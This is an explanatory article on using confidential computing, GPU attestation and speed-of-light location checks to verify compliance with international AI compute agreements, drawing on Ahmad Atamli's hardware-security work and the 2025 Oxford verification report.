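# Ahmad Atamli on confidential computing and GPU trusted execution for verifying compute use

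## Atamli, the 2025 Oxford report and the problem of verifying compute use

Confidential computing means running code on hardware that hides the code and its data from the machine's operator and can prove to an outsider which code it started. Some leading AI chips, including NVIDIA's Hopper generation, already support this. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a state or a company could use it to prove facts about its AI computations, for instance that a training run followed an agreed rule, while keeping the computations secret. Ahmad Atamli, a hardware-security researcher at the University of Southampton, is one of the report's 27 authors.

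### Atamli's work on trusted hardware

Atamli came to the subject from computer security. According to the University of Southampton's profile *Dr Ahmad Atamli*, Atamli earned a degree in electrical and computer engineering at the Technion in Israel in 2012 and a doctorate in system security at Oxford in 2017, became a lecturer in software engineering at Oxford in 2019, and then moved to Southampton to lead hardware-security research. Before the lectureship, Atamli spent years designing secure hardware and communication protocols and was later a postdoctoral researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Ahmad Atamli*. Southampton's current staff page, *Doctor Ahmad Atamli*, lists Atamli in the university's Cyber Security group.

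The doctoral thesis deals with trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor or system that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. By then, ordinary processors already had TEEs such as Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone. Atamli (2017) argued in *Partitioning the Trusted Computing Base of Applications on Commodity Systems* that programmers lacked a method for deciding which parts of a program to put inside them. Atamli's analysis of KNOX, Samsung's security system for phones, showed a consequence of that gap. Despite its secure containers, KNOX could not protect against memory leaks or against faulty code that reads or writes past the end of its allotted memory.

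Atamli devised four ways of dividing a program. The whole application can go into one TEE, the sensitive parts can share a single TEE, each sensitive part can have its own, or a hybrid can mix these arrangements. Atamli-Reineh and Martin published an early version, built around SGX, in *Securing Application with Software Partitioning* in 2015 (Atamli published for some years under the longer surname). The thesis applies the four arrangements to working software, including the Apache web server and OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the web's traffic.

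OpenSSL shows why the choice matters. Heartbleed, a bug discovered in OpenSSL in 2014, let an attacker make a server send back pieces of its memory, including secret keys. If all of OpenSSL runs inside one TEE, the faulty code can still read and leak the keys. Putting the keys and the few functions that need them in a separate TEE prevents this, because the bug can then reach only the memory outside it. Atamli concluded more generally that the design of the container decides whether the protection works. The same is true for AI chips, since a TEE protects against whatever is outside it and its user has to trust everything inside.

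Atamli's work closest to AI chips is IOTEE, a project he led at Southampton. It ran from September 2023 to September 2025 with British research-council funding, according to the University of Birmingham's *IOTEE* page. Cloud computing relies heavily on GPUs and other devices attached to the main processor, but a TEE's protection used to cover only the main processor. In the University of Southampton's project overview, *IOTEE*, the researchers described extending that protection to such accelerators as "currently not possible". They planned to test a proposed remedy, TDISP, a standard for bringing attached devices into a TEE, by building an emulator, modelling the protocol formally and studying attacks on it.

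The "not possible" claim is out of date. NVIDIA's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* describes confidential computing on two generations of the company's chips, including the TDISP method. The other half of the project's question, whether such protection withstands a strong adversary, is still open. The first research need Harack and colleagues list is the resilience of confidential computing against extremely sophisticated cyber attacks.

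### The report and its authors

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the report on 3 July 2025. Atamli is 26th in the author list, which is in approximately descending order of contribution. According to a note beneath the names, each author contributed ideas or writing, but authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. No passage is attributed to a particular author. The parts on chip security fall within Atamli's field, but that does not show who drafted them, so the argument has to be attributed to the group. Three co-authors have since founded a lab at Oxford to turn such ideas into hardware designs. Atamli is not listed among the lab's people on the initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* page.

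The report covers five types of international agreement, from sharing research to regulating weapons. Rules about what happens inside data centers are the ones relevant to confidential computing. The report rates these rules as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

### What a rival can see

The authors define verification as any process by which the parties to an agreement assess each other's compliance. The *Prover* wants to show that it is following a rule, and the *Verifier* checks that claim. Under a treaty, each state may have to act as both. The Prover and Verifier may also be rivals, and the authors plan for a Prover that will cheat if it can get away with it.

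Verification matters because two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet each would rather race than be the only one holding back. If neither can detect cheating, neither has much reason to sign an agreement. Harack and colleagues note that states took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they would not do so until they had solved the problem of verification.

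Cold War arms control made considerable progress using satellites and other means of verification that needed no help from the country under observation. Every nuclear arms agreement before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on them alone. These methods are less suited to verifying how AI chips are used. A satellite image shows roughly how large a data center is, and other sources may suggest what hardware it holds, but the same chips can run a climate simulation one week and train a language model the next with no visible change to the building. Spies may learn more, but their access is intermittent, and a state that publishes their findings may reveal how they got them.

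The Verifier therefore needs the cooperation of the Prover, who has secrets to protect. On-site inspectors could walk through a data center and learn little of value beyond its layout, hardware and cabling, but they would also learn little about what the chips were computing. To judge that, a person or a machine has to examine the code, the data and the model, which a company or an army wants to hide. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it has undermined verification before. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack the regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective checks could expose the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

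The tradeoff gets worse the more a check reveals beyond what it is meant to establish. A check that output only "complied" or "did not comply" would involve almost no tradeoff. The report's two technical schemes are meant to come close to this, one by using features of existing chips and the other by adding new hardware to the network.

Another difficulty is proving that no hidden team is building an AI capability. This is far harder than proving that a capability exists, which a state can do by using it. The Oxford report offers a partial answer based on the limited number of chips. If a state owns a million chips and can account for the work of 950,000, any hidden work must fit on the other 50,000. This limit depends on an accurate count of the state's chips, so secret chip production would invalidate it.

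### Why chips, and how hard a case the authors set themselves

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing hardware, known as "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and nobody can credibly show that no copy remains. Controlling algorithms would also mean controlling the people who know them. Chips, however, are physical objects that inspectors can count, and their supply chain depends on a few companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make cutting-edge chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, also treats compute as one of the most promising places to verify what AI developers do, because advanced AI requires it.

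Harack and colleagues then make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train a large model across several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking as well as large ones.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute yields much more capable AI.
- Militaries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies will use AI for secret work.
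- Future treaties might have to govern even that secret work in detail.

A scheme that works under all four should also work under easier conditions, but it may be more burdensome than necessary. For example, if training had to happen in one place, an enormous data center would be a strong hint of an enormous model, and satellites would be more useful. There was reason not to count on this, since Google had already trained a Gemini model across multiple data centers.

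The second assumption fits less well with the focus on chips, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs and so increase the range of hardware a treaty has to cover. At some point that range includes gaming GPUs, and the authors describe the best of these as nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. They therefore aim for methods that could extend to large numbers of small models. They concede that exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to implement but would leave a significant share of AI work outside it.

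### Hashes, signatures and commitments

The report's two technical schemes for checking computations both depend on cryptographic commitments, which are commonly built from hash functions.

A *hash function* turns any piece of data, whether a word or a whole AI model, into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string. With SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the input, or to find two inputs that give the same string, so a hash can serve as a fingerprint for a file. If a developer alters one number in a model, the new hash looks completely different. Comparing hashes can therefore show that two models are identical, but not that they are nearly identical.

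A *cryptographic commitment* uses a hash to fix data now and reveal it later. Say the Prover keeps a record *m* that reads "run 17: 4,000 chips, 9 days". The Prover picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the record and sends the Verifier only the hash of the two together:

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

The Verifier learns nothing about run 17 from *c*. If a question comes up months later, the Prover hands over *r* and *m*, and the Verifier computes the hash again. If the result equals *c*, this is the record the Prover committed to. If the Prover has changed 4,000 to 3,000, the hashes will not match. Short records are easy to guess, so without the random number the Verifier could hash every plausible combination of chips and days until one matched.

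Commitments also let a Verifier detect forbidden runs while seeing only a small share of the Prover's records. Suppose the Prover commits to 1,000 such records, 50 of which describe forbidden runs, and the Verifier then chooses 60 at random to open. The Verifier sees only 6 percent of the records but has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that describes a forbidden run. The Prover can't replace those records after learning which ones the Verifier picked, because it has already committed to them.

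A *signature* shows who vouches for a piece of data. The signer has a private key, which it never shares, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. It computes the signature from the private key and the data's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, because any change to the data would change its hash and make the check fail. The signer can be a machine such as NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper chip with its own private key in hardware. This kind of key makes remote attestation possible. The device signs a statement of what it is and what software it started, and others can check that statement from a distance.

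The machine's signature matters because a commitment fixes whatever the Prover put in, whether true or false. If the Prover invents the record of run 17 before hashing it, the invented record will still match its hash. The Verifier therefore needs evidence that the record came from the hardware that did the work. A signature can provide that evidence only if the signing key is stored where the Prover, who owns the machine, cannot access it.

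## How a GPU proves its identity and the software it started

NVIDIA puts such a signing key into every Hopper GPU at the factory. It burns a different secret into each chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite. That secret and a small piece of unchangeable start-up code make up the chip's hardware root of trust, on which all its later signatures depend.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the chip gets from there to a signed report. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what they could of the rest. They modified NVIDIA's open-source driver, the software a computer uses to control its GPU, to record what passed between the driver and an H100. They then compared the recordings with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

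### From the fused secret to a signed report

When the GPU starts up, fixed code in the chip checks the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) of a small security processor. That processor checks the next piece of firmware, which checks the one after it. At each step, the GPU runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature.

This still allows many possible versions, since NVIDIA signs every release, including any later found to have flaws. The GPU therefore also takes measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. It combines some of them with the fused secret to derive a new private key, the attestation key. If the chip starts different firmware, it derives a different key.

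Checking software on the host computer then does the following:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates. A certificate is a signed statement of whom a public key belongs to. The first covers the attestation key, and the chip signs it with the identity key from its fuses. The second covers that identity key, and NVIDIA signs it. The other three lead up through the company's provisioning and model certificates to its root certificate. The software uses its own copy of the root, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
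2. It requests the attestation report. The GPU returns 64 records, each containing the hash of one component, together with the versions of its firmware and driver. The attestation key signs all of this.
3. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct values for those versions and compares them with the records. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
4. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. Only then will it run the user's programs.

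Parts of this design remain undocumented. In a talk, NVIDIA said that one security processor on the chip handles attestation, but its patents describe a different one doing so. Gu and colleagues consider this harmless because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. They were more concerned about the control registers, small memory locations that determine how the chip behaves. Confidential mode is supposed to hide most of these from the host. They read all 4.2 million positions in the relevant address range, and 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what these registers do.

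A company renting GPUs may accept such gaps because it already trusts NVIDIA, but a rival state may not. The root certificate, the revocation service and the reference values all come from this one American company, so a state that suspects NVIDIA of helping the other side learns little from a valid signature. The state can't settle the matter by examining the hardware either. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a chip's tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking apart a sample doesn't show that the rest can be trusted.

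### Joining a confidential virtual machine

To provide confidential computing, the GPU has to work with a processor that can run a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer running inside a physical one, under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Normally whoever controls the hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV prevent this by encrypting the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.

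When such a virtual machine starts using a GPU, the driver inside it and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden even from someone who can read their messages. On an H100, they then derive 44 keys from the secret for different kinds of traffic.

The GPU still cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual workaround. The driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies it from there and decrypts it inside its own protected memory, and results return by the same route. Every message carries a tag computed with the key, so an altered message fails the check. Both sides also count messages and feed the count into the encryption, so an attacker cannot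 record a valid message and resend it. With a compatible processor, Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the connection itself and do without the buffer.

The driver encrypts the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of their metadata readable. From their reconstruction, Gu and colleagues concluded that a hostile host could reorder, repeat or omit commands. They also found that the time a transfer takes can reveal its size. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata as well. They could not assess the closed-source part of NVIDIA's software, which handles ordinary GPU programs.

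A remote party has to check the processor as well as the GPU, for two reasons. First, the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings, but not the program that the virtual machine sends to it. Evidence about that program has to come from the processor, which signs a measurement of the software loaded when the virtual machine launched. Second, the software that checks the GPU runs inside the virtual machine, so a Prover who had altered that software could make it report success whatever the GPU returned. A Verifier therefore needs one report from Intel's or AMD's hardware and another from NVIDIA's, and has to trust both manufacturers.

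### What a valid report proves

A valid GPU report proves that it came from a genuine NVIDIA chip with a particular identity, and that the chip had started firmware matching NVIDIA's reference values and was in confidential mode. The identity helps inspectors count chips. If they have a list of a state's chips, the state cannot present one chip twice under different names.

The attestation report does not show the chip's location. Attestation works equally well from an unknown location, so establishing where the chip is takes a separate timing test.

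A report also gives little evidence of what the GPU did earlier. Confidential mode is a setting that takes effect when the GPU restarts, so a Prover could turn it off, train a forbidden model overnight, turn it back on and produce a flawless report in the morning. Harack and colleagues suggest "liveness pings" to make tampering between reports harder. Every few seconds, the Verifier sends each important piece of hardware a cryptographic challenge that it can answer only with its original key. Restarting or modifying a chip would then risk missed replies. But AI chips break down often, so the Verifier needs other information to tell whether a missed reply came from a breakdown or from cheating.

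Finally, a measurement identifies code but not its purpose. The Verifier learns almost nothing from the hash of a program it has never seen. Even a familiar training program can produce a harmless or prohibited model, depending on the data, so finding out which requires testing the workload itself.

### Support and cost by chip generation

Large AI models need many GPUs working together, and confidential computing can cover more than one. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes a mode in which eight Hopper GPUs share one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists that mode for the H100 and H200, and multi-GPU use for the Blackwell B200. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, wrote in April that current implementations do not support multi-GPU work, but this claim came from an earlier proposal for verification hardware and was already out of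 date. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, have since run both training and inference (running a finished model) on eight B200s in confidential mode.

In its eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA's Hopper generation does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so someone able to tap the connection inside the server could read the data. NVIDIA does include the switches that carry this traffic in the attestation. The Blackwell generation encrypts the traffic. Rubin, the newest generation, extends the protected area from a single server to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

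| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs | Encrypted |

The Rubin figures are from NVIDIA's product page. NVIDIA says manufacturers are already building the racks in volume, but its list of supported platforms for confidential containers, one way of deploying the technology, does not yet include them.

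Ansari's broader conclusion has held up better than the claim about multiple GPUs. The largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, so even a Rubin rack covers only part of a run. To verify a whole run, the Prover would have to attest many protected groups and account for the data passing between them.

Like NVIDIA, Google now has a confidential AI chip, the first confidential version of its TPU. This widens the range of chips a treaty could cover, but attestation does not carry over from one company's chips to another's. A Verifier would have to examine each company's root of trust, certificates and reference values separately. Older chips without confidential computing need to be checked another way.

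Asad and Grunseid's benchmark, dated June 2026, gives an idea of the cost. They used one server with eight B200s and Intel processors, and ran the same work with confidential computing on and off, keeping the disks and GPUs the same. These were the slowdowns:

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
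| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Inference with poorly suited software or settings | 30–40% |

Calculation on the GPU itself barely slowed. The delay came from communication, because each task that the processor sends to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which raised the time to submit it from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. A test program that submitted 181 tasks one by one for each step of a model's output ran 2.4 times slower in confidential mode. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the tasks and submitted them together, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. Operators can thus fix much of the 30 to 40 percent performance penalty in software.

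Training is harder to speed up because its entire slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. A 100-day run would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer. A state that wanted an agreement might accept that delay, but a company in a close race would notice it. The total slowdown from verification could be larger, because the benchmark did not measure the time added by attestation, start-up, or traffic between servers. Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect efficiently. They assumed the system was secure and measured only how much it slowed the work.

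### Physical attacks and joint inspection

The main objection to the scheme is that this security might not hold up under a treaty. A cloud company has little reason to take its own chips apart, but a Prover under a treaty owns the machines, could gain a great deal from a forged report, and can work on the hardware in private for years.

NVIDIA did not design Hopper to withstand that opponent. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the protection should stop "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device that reads the connection between processor and GPU, but they list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. A sophisticated attacker might open the chip's packaging and probe the circuits inside. Gu and colleagues point out that this is technically difficult and likely to ruin the chip. But a state with 100,000 chips can accept losing many of them, and if it extracts the key from even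 one, it can sign false reports in that chip's name.

An attacker could also get in through the processor. Researchers have found a series of flaws in both Intel's and AMD's protections, which the companies have had to fix with updates. Since the Oxford report appeared, researchers have also shown that an attacker with physical access can defeat protections on current server hardware. Harack and colleagues had already doubted that confidential computing would be robust enough for agreements between states. They thought a state with strong cyber capabilities might find flaws that let it steal the hidden data or corrupt the checks.

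They therefore propose guarding the hardware as well. The Verifier's inspectors would first confirm which machines are in a data center and how they are connected. They would return when the Prover replaced or rearranged equipment, at random times, and whenever the Verifier demanded a visit. Between visits, cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and other sensors would monitor whether anyone opened a machine. Each monitoring device could have its own root of trust, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several independent systems without setting off any of them. Nuclear arms control already relies on extensive inspection and monitoring of buildings and equipment.

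The chip therefore only has to resist attack until someone notices, rather than for months in a hostile laboratory. Ansari reaches a similar view by comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, arguing that the standard should be hardware that reveals tampering, because no hardware can be made tamper-proof against everyone. Ansari also considers physical inspection possible today, but thinks attestation on AI chips still needs research before governments could rely on it for this purpose.

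Harack and colleagues believe that monitoring, done correctly, need not weaken the Prover's security at all. That seems optimistic given their own example: detailed readings of a GPU's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can leak data even when confidential computing is on. They propose using coarser readings and keeping them private during analysis. Monitoring could also complicate repairs, because AI chips fail often and inspectors might have to be present whenever a technician opens a rack. Harack and colleagues leave the cost of this to further research.

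It is harder to rule out that the Prover copied a chip's key before the inspectors arrived, because cameras can only show that nobody has opened the chip since monitoring began. For new chips, the two sides could monitor the supply chain and install the hardware with inspectors present, as the Oxford report suggests. The chips that states and companies already own have no record of such monitoring. This weakens one of the scheme's main attractions, that it could start with hardware already in use.

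Inspection also does little against software attacks, because a camera can't record someone exploiting a firmware flaw over the network. Attestation helps somewhat, since the report identifies the firmware version a GPU has started and the Verifier can reject results from a version with a known flaw. It would not protect against a flaw that only the Prover knows about.

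## How a chip's location can be checked

Attestation does not show where a chip is, so it cannot by itself verify compliance with rules about location, such as a treaty that allows large training runs only in declared data centers or an export law that bars chips from certain countries. Checking compliance with these rules requires a second test based on the speed of light.

### Timing a signed reply

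The test needs a server at a known position and a chip with its own private key. It has four steps:

1. The server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

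*d* = *ct*/2

Here *t* is the time on the clock and *c* is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. The random number has to be new each time, because otherwise the Prover could collect signed replies in advance and play them back from a computer beside the server.

Suppose the Verifier receives a reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, so the chip is at most about 1,500 km away. Most internet traffic runs through glass fiber, where light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so a limit of about 1,000 km is more realistic for an ordinary connection. But radio waves travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so a Prover who built a chain of radio links could reply in time from farther away. A Verifier who expects cheating should use the 1,500 km limit.

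One server can only place the chip inside a circle around that server. A second server adds another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. If the servers are 1,600 km apart and each shows that the chip is within 1,000 km of it, the overlap is a lens 400 km wide and 1,200 km long. Servers in other directions shrink this area further.

The measured time also includes delays unrelated to the chip's distance, such as those from detours in the cable route, queues in network equipment and producing the signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, assuming the signal travels at full light speed. A Prover can deliberately add delay but cannot remove the travel time, so delay only widens the area where the chip could be. A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip may be far away or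 nearby on a bad connection. A workable rule would therefore require the Prover to show that each chip is in a permitted location, rather than require the Verifier to show that it is in a forbidden one.

Location verification works only if the signing key is held in the chip and nowhere else. A Prover with a copy of the key could put it on a laptop beside the server, and the laptop would answer immediately even if the chip were on another continent. If only the chip has the key, the laptop has to forward the challenge to the chip and wait for the answer, which increases the measured response time. Location verification therefore depends on the same hardware root of trust as attestation, and a physical attack that extracts the key defeats both.

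### Tying the location to the workload

A timed reply shows that a certain key was near a server at one moment, and an attestation report shows what software a machine started. If the Verifier collects the two pieces of evidence separately, both can be genuine even if the Prover passes the timing test with a chip in a declared data center and runs the workload on another chip elsewhere.

The Verifier therefore has to check that both signatures trace back to the same chip, using the certificates that link the chip's keys to its factory identity. It also has to confirm that the results it receives came from that machine. To support this, the confidential virtual machine can create a key for its connection to the Verifier and put a hash of that key in the processor's signed report. The details of this step matter because researchers showed in 2026 that an attacker could redirect some attested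 connections to a machine other than the one the user meant to reach.

The Verifier would have to locate every chip used in a training run, and repeat the tests often enough that nobody could move a chip between them.

### Prototypes and NVIDIA's software

The timing method does not require a new chip. Developers have demonstrated it on NVIDIA's H100, as Dorsey noted in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

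NVIDIA also offers Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and released free of charge in May 2026. A data center operator installs a program on its machines that sends information about the GPUs to a service NVIDIA runs. Accounts of how it determines location differ. PC Gamer, summarizing a Reuters report, described software that uses the chips' confidential computing features and estimates location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* attributes the estimate to network data and system settings. NVIDIA's own release post describes grouping machines by the physical or cloud location in which the operator enrolled them, which sounds more like labeling their location than measuring it.

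According to NVIDIA's installation guide, attestation within Fleet Intelligence requires Blackwell or newer GPUs and applies to machines that are not in confidential mode. Hopper GPUs can run the software only without attestation, so an operator could in principle alter the open-source program and send NVIDIA false data. The product also does not yet tie a measured location to a confidential workload, which a treaty would need.

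NVIDIA nevertheless now relies on this software for export compliance. The software was optional at first, but companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips must now use it to prove where their GPUs are, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

### Locating a GPU without a manufacturer's key

Many rented GPUs give the customer no access to attestation. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to locate such GPUs using only ordinary software and network timing. Their first attempt used 30 public servers to locate a machine in Sofia. The tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, and the result could not rule out Reykjavik as the machine's location.

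They did much better with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions. Using 168 of these devices, they placed a B200 within 44 km of the data center named by the provider. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which alone showed that the chip was within 79 km of it. Accuracy depends mainly on having a server nearby. An older V100 had no usable device that close, so the tightest limit from any one device was 298 km, and the full set placed it within 270 km.

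They had to discard one more device. It recorded a reply in under a millisecond even though its registered position was far away, so that position was evidently wrong. The same kind of error could help someone cheat, because a server secretly located near a hidden chip would make the chip appear to be at the server's official address. Parties to a treaty would therefore need to check the servers' positions too.

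Alpay and Alpay had no signing key to identify the GPU, so they measured how long each of its processing units took to reach different parts of its memory. The timing pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy use, and it distinguished two GPUs perfectly, although these were different models. They rely on earlier research for telling apart two GPUs of the same model.

Alpay and Alpay argue that this pattern defeats relays because a nearby machine cannot reproduce it. But in the B200 test, the timed replies came from a network port on the host computer, not from the GPU, so a machine at the declared site could answer the timing test and pass the GPU program on to a chip elsewhere. The method is therefore better suited to a customer checking a provider's claims than to a state checking a rival. Alpay and Alpay consider hardware attestation stronger where it is available.

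### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to be able to detect smuggling. As introduced in May 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, according to Legis1. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that it allows a year and lets the department choose among several mechanisms. The options include timed signals and periodic audits, so the bill could become law without requiring any chip to respond to a timed signal. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give operators time to move chips.

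The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed that the company could do the tracking, though never in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the outlet's questions. The H100 demonstrations support Foster on whether timing a chip is possible, but they do not show whether it would stop a smuggler who is willing to attack the hardware.

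The act had not become law at last report. In July 2026 its supporters expected the Senate to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Negotiations on that bill were continuing in mid-November, and the final text was due in December. Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU.

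### Registries, pings and undeclared chips

A Verifier needs a list of chips before it can test them. Harack and colleagues describe a chip registry that would record a unique identifier for each chip, its current owner and perhaps its location. Without identifiers, an owner could swap one chip for another of the same model undetected.

If the registry takes updates over the internet, each chip needs a private key so that nobody can impersonate it. If inspectors update the registry only during visits, it might be enough for them to glue glitter to each chip and photograph it. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so the next inspector can confirm it is the same chip by comparing it with the photograph.

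Liveness pings, the Verifier's regular challenges to each chip, could keep such a registry current between visits. If the Verifier also times the replies, each ping also tests the chip's location, and the Prover could hardly move a chip without leaving a gap in its replies. The chips would need some connection to the internet, which a secret facility may not want to provide. Harack and colleagues think operators could restrict the connection to only the messages the test needs, so it should not create new vulnerabilities.

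Neither a registry nor pings reveal undeclared chips. A registry lists only the chips someone has entered, and the Verifier can notice a missing reply only from a chip it knows about. A state could answer every ping correctly and still keep thousands of other chips in a building it never declared.

To find unregistered chips, the parties could monitor the supply chain, starting with the lithography machines that any advanced chip factory needs, and compare the number of chips made with the number registered. They could also look for a hidden data center's electricity use, or for its heat, which infrared sensors can detect from a distance. Ansari considers coarse detection of this kind possible today, but notes that the parties could not tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

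Small sites would be harder to find from their power use. Ansari's example of the steady, high power use that makes large training runs distinctive is the language model BLOOM, whose training used only about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is roughly what 120 American homes use, and it would be easy to overlook in a national grid.

A state could help by disclosing how its power grid is laid out, but the grid is a military target. Harack and colleagues suggest a private computation that compares the state's declaration with the Verifier's own estimates and outputs only whether they agree. Even this could leak secrets. The Verifier could choose its estimates so that the answers reveal where the large power users are, and the Prover could learn how much the Verifier already knows.

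### Keeping military sites secret

A precise registry of where military chips are located would help anyone planning to bomb them. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that accurate location checks could create a severe conflict between transparency and security for armed forces, and they offer two ways to reduce this conflict.

One option is to make the location less accurate. The Prover could do this itself by delaying its replies, since a delay can only widen the area where the chip might be. It would have to vary the delay from server to server, because if it added the same 10 milliseconds everywhere, the Verifier could work out the chip's position from the differences between the servers' times. Coarse results are adequate for a chip deep inside a large country but much less useful in a region of small countries. For example, the area within 1,000 km of a server in Sofia includes both Vienna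 and Ankara.

The other option is to record a chip's "logical" location, meaning that a state or another known institution publicly takes responsibility for the chip without disclosing where it is. That institution would have to back up its claims about the chip when challenged, for instance by admitting inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest that every state could take responsibility for all the chips within its borders, which they consider technically simple but politically difficult. Much of the difficulty comes from the inspections, because inspectors who visit a secret site learn where it is. A rival could also demand access for reasons unrelated to AI, unless the agreement carefully limits such requests.

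## How a workload can be checked, on existing chips or with new hardware

Attestation and timing do not show whether the work on a chip followed a rule. To check this, Harack and colleagues propose testing the code, the data and the resulting model in a neutral data center, which both sides build and inspect together and where neither can read the other's secrets.

### The shared scheme

The Oxford report's two technical schemes have the same structure. For a training run, it works like this:

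1. The Prover trains the model in its own data center, after both sides have inspected the hardware. During the run, the machines make cryptographic commitments to the code, the training data and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The Verifier gets the commitments, and the Prover keeps the originals.
2. The Prover later encrypts the originals and sends them to the neutral data center.
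3. Machines there decrypt them in protected memory and compute the commitments again. If they match, the Prover has submitted the true originals.
4. The same machines run the Verifier's secret tests on the material. Both sides receive the result and nothing else.
5. The machines delete the material.

The tests could search the training data for banned material, add up the computation used, or prompt the finished model to see whether it has a forbidden skill. They could also repeat parts of the run to confirm that the declared code and data produce the declared model. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

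The Verifier keeps its tests secret so that the Prover can't train a model to pass them. But a secret test could also be used to spy on the Prover by hiding pieces of its data in the test results. Harack and colleagues therefore want both sides to review the code before it runs, and to be able to run their own checks on any part the other side has hidden.

If the automated tests give an unclear answer, a human assessor could examine selected material inside the facility and send out a single yes or no. But the assessor would still remember the material afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest barring assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years. They also consider making assessors live in isolation, but think this unworkable in most cases.

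If the model is tested after the run, the Prover could start using a forbidden model before anyone checks it. To prevent this, the Prover's hardware could encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each side, and the Verifier would release its key only once the model had passed. This gives the Verifier considerable power, because in a serious dispute the Prover might never get to use a model it had paid to train.

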